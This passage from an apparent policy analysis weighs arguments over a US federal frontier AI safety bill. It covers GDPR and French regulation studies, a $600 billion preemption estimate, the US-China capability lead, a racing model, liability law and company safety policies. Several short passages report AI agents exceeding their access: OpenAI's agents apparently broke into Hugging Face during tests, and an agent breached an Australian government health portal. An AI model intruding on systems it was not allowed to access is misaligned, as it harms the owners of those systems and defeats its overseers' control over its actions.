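A larger market share did not mean more business. If the leading supplier goes from 80 customers to 76 while a small one goes from 20 to 12, the leader's share rises from 80 to 86 percent even though it has lost customers. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition in the Short Term* quotes Johnson as saying that he "wouldn't say Google and Facebook are wearing party hats." The study supports the claim that regulation can hurt small firms more than large ones, but it doesn't show that Google would have been wise to lobby for the law. The theory of raised rivals' costs requires the leader's profit to rise, and the researchers did not measure prices or profits.

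By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and market concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6 percent fewer suppliers and concentration was 6.3 percent higher. Websites may have learned to comply, or may have stopped worrying, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Sites had also been adding suppliers for years before the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to remove that trend, so they put more weight on the one-week results. They note that Peukert and colleagues also found a rise in concentration, using data collected from the United States.

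Providers of privacy-compliance services clearly gained, as websites more than doubled their use of these services. A federal audit requirement would presumably benefit AI auditors in the same way, so their support for such a law deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

### France's 50-employee threshold

Many French labour rules begin when a firm has 50 employees, which creates a different sort of natural experiment. At that size, a firm must have a health and safety committee, a union representative, and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used tax and patent records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when first observed. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with size but dropped suddenly just below 50 employees.

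Firms of that size might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the researchers also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand grew. For example, a firm that already exported cars to China would benefit when Chinese car imports rose sharply, regardless of conditions in France. On average, a 10 percent increase in a firm's market led to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, presumably because growth would have pushed them over the threshold.

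Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these patterns. They estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. These estimates depend on many more assumptions than the drop below 50 employees does. Because the model treats the rules as a tax, it does not count benefits such as safer workplaces.

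Only the number of incremental patents fell. According to the researchers, a small advance may leave a firm just over the threshold, where the extra costs outweigh the gain, so a firm that does innovate has reason to try for a large advance. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold could have a similar effect. Some AI developers might train models just below it, while others might go far beyond it in one step, and it is not clear that a safety law should encourage such large jumps.

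Other studies found that labour rules can help innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite two papers by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, one on four rich countries and one on American states that adopted job protections at different times. In both, stronger protection against dismissal was associated with more innovation. The proposed reason is that employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot threaten to fire them and keep the benefits. But Autor, Kerr and Kugler used the same differences between states and found that employment and productivity fell. Another team found that Spanish firms innovated more after the government relaxed a rule that depended on firm size. The effect of regulation on innovation evidently depends on the rule, and none of these studies concerns safety audits.

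### The $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener estimates what preemption would save the federal government. He starts from forecasts of what AI could do for the economy and assumes how much of that gain depends on preemption. He does not use data on the effects of any state law.

The smaller part of the estimate is a $39 billion saving on government contracts. Wagener starts with $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over ten years. He assumes that preemption would raise contractors' use of AI by 20 percent and that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive, which gives a saving of 3 percent (0.2 × 0.15).

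He bases the other $561 billion on Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which projects that AI will make US output 1.5 percent higher by 2035. Wagener calculates that this would add about $659 billion to output in 2035 and $3.2 trillion over the decade. He multiplies the ten-year total by 17.3 percent, the usual federal tax share of the economy, to get $561 billion.

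He wrongly attributes all of this growth to preemption. His table compares an economy with preemption and the full gain from AI to one with no gain from AI. That comparison is right only if state laws would prevent AI from adding anything to the economy for ten years. He does argue that conflicting laws could eventually slow adoption "to a crawl", but slow adoption would still produce some gain. The contract estimate is based on only a 20 percent difference in adoption.

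The results change a great deal with the assumption. The last three rows of this table suppose that Penn Wharton's forecast describes a country that keeps its state laws, and that tax revenue from AI rises in proportion to adoption:

| What preemption does | Cheaper contracts | Extra tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's assumptions | $39 billion | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| Half of CCIA's effect in both parts | $19.5 billion | $280.5 billion | $300 billion |
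| Raises adoption by 20 percent in both parts | $39 billion | $112 billion | $151 billion |
| Raises adoption by 10 percent in both parts | $19.5 billion | $56 billion | $76 billion |
| Does not change adoption | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both parts depend on faster adoption, so if state laws do not slow AI down, even the $39 billion disappears. On Wagener's figures, if state laws postponed the whole gain by one year, it would cost the Treasury roughly $100 billion over the decade, and the estimated loss of $561 billion would require a delay of ten years.

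Penn Wharton Budget Model also has a "very preliminary" estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA credits preemption alone with $600 billion. Part of the difference may come from what each counts. For instance, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, includes higher interest rates among the ways AI-driven growth would affect the budget, but Wagener leaves them out.

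He had published a lower figure six months earlier. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion, even though it assumed that AI raises its users' productivity by 25 percent, compared with 15 percent in the May version. The May total is more than twice as large mainly because it adds the same $120 billion of output every year, while the gain in the November version grows each year.

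In CCIA's defence, Penn Wharton's forecast is the most cautious of the four that Wagener considered. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about $4.5 trillion a year by 2035. If that is right and the gain builds up at the same pace, a 10 percent difference in adoption would be worth about $380 billion in taxes. Preemption could therefore save a large amount even if its effect on adoption were modest. But estimating the saving requires measuring how much state laws slow adoption, which CCIA assumes instead.

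The estimate also covers removing all state laws that single out AI. The original FRONTIER Act would override state rules in only three areas related to catastrophic risk, so it would produce only part of any saving.

### Counting state laws

CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025, using a list by the National Conference of State Legislatures. The count is broken down by state but not by subject, so it does not show how many of the bills would bind the companies that develop AI models. Fewer than 12 percent of the bills became law. New York introduced 131 of the bills and enacted five.

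The conference had last updated the list on July 10, 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53 that September and New York's signed the RAISE Act in December. The list of 131 laws therefore omits two of the three main state laws on frontier developers. A company worried about frontier safety rules has to read only a handful of statutes. It may also have to follow many of the others for different reasons, such as where it sells or how its customers use the model.

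The list is also a poor guide to which states regulate frontier AI. Texas passed 12 of the 131 laws, North Dakota and Utah 10 each, and Maryland and Montana nine each. California had passed three by July.

Opponents also cite forecasts for particular laws. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, points to a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law dealt with discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, a month before it was due to take effect, so nobody can check the forecast against results.

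### Whether frontier rules would work the same way

The GDPR applied to anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including a single programmer with one free app. It also disrupted the way many of these businesses made money, and in the German survey, 38 percent of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. The FRONTIER Act would not apply to a small app developer, and an audit does not stop a company from selling its product. The studies of venture capital and apps are therefore good evidence against broad duties on everyone who uses AI, but weak evidence against audits for the few companies that train frontier models.

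Two of the problems could still carry over. One is legal uncertainty, which Jia, Jin and Wagman suggest as a reason investors held back in Europe. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and an investor would have trouble predicting the result.

The other is the customer's preference for a big supplier. Websites dropped small suppliers out of caution, and an exemption for small AI companies would not prevent a bank from doing the same. The bank might prefer the larger developer because that developer has passed an audit that its smaller competitor never had to take. The effect should be weaker than under the GDPR, because the GDPR made websites themselves liable for how they shared data, while the FRONTIER Act puts its duties on the developer. It would be stronger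 if Congress also made customers responsible for choosing a safe model.

The French study is relevant to any developer close to one of the bill's thresholds. For a company just entering the top tier, with $5 billion in revenue and $500 million in profit, a burden like the French one, at 2.6 percent of profit, would come to about $13 million a year. But the French costs grow with payroll, so they keep discouraging a firm from growing after it has crossed the threshold. An audit fee would grow much more slowly.

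A company just entering the middle tier could have only $50 million in revenue but would be spending about $333 million a year on development. If the safety plan and yearly audit together cost $10 million, that would be 20 percent of its revenue but only 3 percent of its development spending. Such a company relies on its investors' money, so its ability to cover the cost would depend on whether they would pay 3 percent more.

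Delay could cost far more than the audit. A company that spends $10 billion on development over three years spends about $64 million a week. If it had to stop for a week while it waited for an official decision, it could lose as much as six years of $10 million audits would cost. The FRONTIER Act's audits should not cause such a wait, but a law that let the government hold back each model until it had finished its tests could delay every model.

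## Measurements that bear on the China argument

The argument about China also depends on delay. It works only if American models lead by a measurable margin, safety rules would delay them by more than that margin, China would not slow down as well, and coming second would be worse than coming first with less safe models. The American lead has been measured well. Whether the other three conditions hold depends heavily on which rule Congress would pass.

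### How far ahead American models are

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one index of capability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen months.

The US government's own estimate comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and calculates the chance of success from the difference between them. It fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of five fields. DeepSeek's model scored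 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model roughly matched GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure seems more reliable, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included problems that developers could not have trained on. But CAISI is an agency of one of the two rival countries, and it converts scores to months by fitting trend lines to a small number of leading models.

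Other studies found near parity. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But gaps in test scores don't measure how far behind one model is in time, and two models that can both do nearly everything on a test will always look close. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78.

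The gap also changes quickly. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at the time, but by mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent on a British and American government test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

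By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports those scores and an estimate that the lag could reach nine months. Part of the change since summer comes from the index's new mix of tests, on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

Some widely quoted figures measure a different gap, the one between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly advocacy. Barry's *Open-weight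 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on cyber tasks alone at six to seven months.

The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models gives some indication of how far China lags. But the gap would shrink without any progress in China if an American company released a better open model. It would also overstate China's lag if a Chinese company kept a better model closed, as Alibaba does with its larger Qwen 4.

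All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that the Chinese developer Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while American laboratories take months. If so, the American lead is longer than comparisons of released models suggest. David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Most of the recent estimates fall between four and nine months.

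### What a safeguard costs in time

Companies rarely publish how long their safety tests take. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate its newer models. So without a law, developers largely decide how long to test. Since companies already test their models, only the extra delay a law causes should count against it.

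The table compares several delays with leads of four and eight months, under the pessimistic assumption that all American progress stops during the delay while Chinese progress continues.

| Measure | Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report within 72 hours | None | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly audit of a safety plan | None | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-release test of three weeks (invented) | 3 weeks | 17% | 9% |
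| FRONTIER Act suspension, one final order | Up to 90 days | 74% | 37% |
| Test as long as GPT-4's | 6 months | 150% | 75% |
| Moratorium of one year (invented) | 12 months | 300% | 150% |

Audits and reports take up staff time, but they would use up almost none of the measured lead. The suspension is an emergency power, though the Secretary of Commerce could renew it. A long moratorium could use up the whole lead.

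The pessimistic assumption may also be wrong about China. The Korea Times reports that on September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A developer cannot distill a model that it cannot query, so a later American release would delay some Chinese developers too. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they rely on distillation. If that is true, the delay would be small, and so would the benefit of the American campaign against distillation.

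### Whether China would keep going

China already checks AI services before the public can use them. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Much of this concerns political content. The measures exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, so they would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model for its own use. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers loss of human control but is voluntary.

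This is close to the approval process Sacks fears, though for different dangers, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier while complying with it. They might have been closer without it, but their example is evidence against the idea that a country will lose the AI race if it requires any check before release.

Z.ai showed some caution about dangerous capabilities when it held back the downloadable weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. One company's decision about one model doesn't show that Beijing would accept a limit on training. The opponents are probably right that China would not slow down merely because America did.

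Chinese AI development may slow down anyway, for lack of chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to such chips. The race depends on the difference between the two countries' speeds. If safety rules slowed American developers by 5 percent and chip controls slowed Chinese ones by 10 percent, the American lead would keep growing.

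People who expect China to catch up anyway often cite its electricity and its engineers. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, answers that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but cannot turn it into computing without advanced chips. She also cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Her point about chips is convincing for a pause of some months, but her point about researchers is weaker because the sample leaves out everyone who trained in China and stayed there.

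### The dialogue with Beijing

On September 25, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on development.

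In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. If they do, the administration will be discussing with China a kind of test that no US federal law requires.

The channel may need such a law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A federal reporting rule would therefore help the President carry out his agreement.

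The dialogue is much weaker evidence that China would agree to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### When rivals cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) as a competition between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where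 *e* stands for enmity.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore gains by overtaking if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so *d*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

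With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.6. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be perfectly safe.

This is the best theoretical support the China argument has. A rule that required more safety than the lead allowed would let a rival who had taken fewer precautions win, leaving the world less safe than without the rule. Yet the same formula also supports a rule that requires no more safety than the lead allows, and it gives halving the enmity the same effect as doubling the lead. Both sides would also gain from an enforceable agreement to be perfectly safe, unless each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

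The researchers also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. If two completely hostile teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, average safety is 1/2 when neither team knows either capability and 1/3 when both teams know both. A team that learns its lead is tiny has to cut its precautions sharply. By this reasoning, frequent headlines about a vanishing American lead could do some harm even when they are accurate.

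The model has a single finish line and assumes that greater safety always slows development. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of seven months into a value of *d*, or how to measure *e*. Congress can therefore use the model to understand how a race could go wrong, but not to determine how strict a rule can be.

### Whether second place is worse

Opponents can make a strong case that coming second to China in AI would be dangerous. The American advantage is large in hacking, where a government that finds a software flaw first can use it before anyone repairs it. If AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a lead of a few months might also grow. An agreement with China would be hard to verify, because satellites can find a large data center but cannot show what its chips are computing. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a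 huge germ weapons program for about two decades.

Dario Amodei accepts much of this. In the passage from his September essay that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and that they should keep the lead as large as possible. So the disagreement between Amodei and Sacks is partly about whether to give up any of the lead for safety.

A rule can be worth some risk of losing first place. In an invented example, coming first is worth 0.7 with today's precautions and 0.8 with a new rule that prevents some disasters. Coming second is worth 0.3, and without the rule the chance of coming second is 10 percent. The expected value without the rule is 0.66 (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so the rule is worth having unless it raises the chance of coming second above 28 percent. If coming second were worth nothing, the limit would be about 21 percent. An audit that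 delays nothing would barely change the chance of coming second, so it would pass this test however bad second place was.

A lead in unsafe AI can also harm the country that holds it. The company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July was American, and Australia, an American ally, later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. A lead is worth little if China can steal the model. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents including the theft of a model's parameters, so on this point a safety rule and the race with China require the same thing.

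Qian's main objection is that the argument could be made however large the American lead became. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, the argument for rejecting a three-week test would be as good with a two-year lead as with a four-month lead.

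## Liability law and voluntary promises in place of rules

People can oppose new AI rules and still believe that AI can cause harm. David Sacks argues that a company that releases a dangerous model will be held liable in court and lose customers, so it already has good reason to be careful. House Speaker Mike Johnson adds that the companies can police themselves. Court rulings and the economics of liability bear on Sacks's claim, and the companies' record of keeping promises bears on Johnson's.

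### Laws that already reach AI developers

Trump is right that governments already have considerable power over AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Justice Department can prosecute hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. States have their own consumer-protection laws. Anyone a company harms can also sue it for negligence, defamation or a defective product, mostly under state law.

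State attorneys general have been especially active. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not, especially for children. Their complaints also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that these states did not wait for federal AI rules.

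The suits also show a drawback of relying on courts. Counting Florida's, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel, and they could reach nine different answers about one product. Opponents of federal regulation who dislike a patchwork of state AI laws should expect a similar patchwork from state liability law.

The federal hacking law fits AI agents poorly because it mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a Perplexity agent that shops on Amazon for its users. The court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It limited its holding to that agent's dealings with Amazon and excluded "the broader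 landscape surrounding agentic AI", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

Mike Masnick of Techdirt takes the ruling to mean that a person always does the accessing, and that the hard part is identifying that person. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI is the obvious candidate. But the company could answer that nobody there intended a break-in. That would make prosecution difficult, though a victim who sued for negligence would not need to prove intent.

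### Whether AI software is a product

Under strict product liability, a victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to goods and not to services or ideas, so whether it covers a chatbot depends largely on whether the chatbot counts as a product.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida let the suit go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker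 of a component, which matters to frontier developers because thousands of other companies build products on their models.

The parties settled in January 2026, before trial. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats it as a real change, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for the defence side, says it is still an open question whether software counts as a product. McGuireWoods also thinks the settlement left the broader questions unanswered. The cautious reading seems right, because Conway decided only whether the mother would have a case if her allegations were true.

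AI companies are now asking other courts to reject the idea. Google argued in May that chatbots' changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In San Francisco, where a judge joined twelve suits against OpenAI in February, the company called ChatGPT a "software based service" (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In October, OpenAI told a Florida federal court hearing suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). It asked the court again in late November to dismiss those suits (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

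Any defendant may make such arguments, and the arguments may be correct. But Sacks wants product liability to replace regulation, and the largest companies are arguing that it doesn't apply to them. If they win, his alternative would be much weaker in the United States. The European Union has avoided this problem because its new liability directive expressly counts software as a product.

FIRE, a free-speech group, makes a better objection to product liability. Its *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes two mushroom hunters who relied on a mistaken guidebook and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. FIRE fears that developers who must pay for every harmful answer will stop their models from discussing medicine or home repairs, and it cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against developers. Opponents of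 regulation who worry about censorship by an AI agency should take this seriously, because a damages award can suppress speech too. FIRE grants that an AI agent that takes actions in the world may be different. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is not expressing an idea, so the objection is weakest for the harms that the frontier bills address.

Victims can also win without product liability. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to them, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In July a Delaware judge let the commentator Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false statements its AI had made about him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that Delaware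 requires only that a plaintiff's allegations be conceivable at this stage, a lower bar than in federal court.

In most states, people who suffer only financial losses, without injury or property damage, also usually cannot recover them from a stranger who was merely negligent. If an AI agent's cyberattack disabled a payment network for a week, many shops that lost sales might get nothing. A bipartisan group of senators evidently thinks the law has gaps. On September 30, the group proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

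### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared regulation with liability and identified four considerations for choosing between them. Regulation sets precautions in advance, while liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards, which gives it a reason to choose precautions itself.

Liability has the advantage when companies know more than officials about the risks and the cost of reducing them. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or would often escape a suit because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears only years later, or is hard to trace. Shavell concluded that society should often use both.

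AI developers surely know more about their models than any agency does, which is a good argument for liability. The difficulty is the size of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It prevents an expected $800 million of harm a year (0.008 × $100 billion), so society's net gain is $300 million a year.

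A company that would have to pay the full $100 billion also saves $800 million by taking the precaution, so it takes it. A company with only $10 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it only $80 million, and it doesn't take it. The table also covers the case where victims can prove who harmed them only half the time.

| Most the company can pay | Chance that victims prove their case | Expected saving from the precaution | Does it spend $500 million? |
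|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | $800 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | 50% | $400 million | No |
| $10 billion | 100% | $80 million | No |
| $10 billion | 50% | $40 million | No |

In this example, liability alone works only if the amount the company can pay, multiplied by the chance that victims prove their case, is at least $62.5 billion. A company that can pay the full $100 billion would take the precaution if victims had at least a 62.5 percent chance of proving their case, but one that can pay only $62.5 billion would do so only if they were certain to prove it. A small developer could not pay nearly that much. The leading AI companies could on paper, since investors value some of them at more than $1 trillion, but that value depends on future profits, and much of it could vanish after a disaster.

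The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, which are also the ones lawsuits deter most. A small company with a dangerous model has less to lose in court and would have fewer duties under the bill. This makes sense if only large companies can build the most dangerous models, but it leaves a gap if small companies become able to build them too.

Courts could narrow the difference by setting damages higher than the harm in the cases that reach them. If victims can prove only half of all cases, doubling the damages restores the right incentive, provided the company can pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposing punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a company that takes such risks pays while it still exists. This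 is a stronger version of the opponents' position than Sacks's, but it would require judges to estimate how close an incident came to disaster, and courts do not normally award damages on that basis.

So liability works better for traceable harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as an agent deleting a client's records, than for larger or untraceable ones, such as an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice. Tracing can also depend on the company's help. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A rule requiring developers to keep records and report incidents would strengthen liability by giving plaintiffs better evidence.

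### What insurers cover

Insurance could help a company pay for more of the harm it causes. It could also encourage caution if insurers charged careful developers less, as they charge less for buildings with sprinklers. Neither is happening on a large scale for catastrophic AI risks.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.3 percent of the harm in the example. The newspaper reported the next month that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some specialist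 insurers sell cover against AI errors, but mostly to businesses that use AI and for limited sums.

Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company preparing a share sale has legal reasons to stress what might go wrong. But insurers are also reluctant to provide cover, although they would earn premiums if they thought they could price the risk. Their reluctance shows that the danger is hard to estimate, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

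### Company safety policies

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten version, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time. The new policy does require public roadmaps and risk reports, which outsiders can check.

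OpenAI had already made a similar exception for itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies made their revisions because of competition, which is also the reason they give for wanting a law. The revisions are a problem for Johnson's position, because promises that lapse when a rival behaves badly don't protect the public under competitive pressure. They also hurt the companies' credibility, since people who relied on the earlier promises have less reason to rely on the new ones.

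The law can make some promises binding. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. They may change the framework but must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. The eight state suits also try to hold OpenAI to its promises. Bernard and Hendrix list an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing to safety research among the alleged signs of a false front. If the states win, companies will have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones.

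### The White House Accord

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Altman promised to match him. Neither promise has been easy for outsiders to verify. The administration's voluntary accord, which six companies signed on September 29, addresses some of the same issues.

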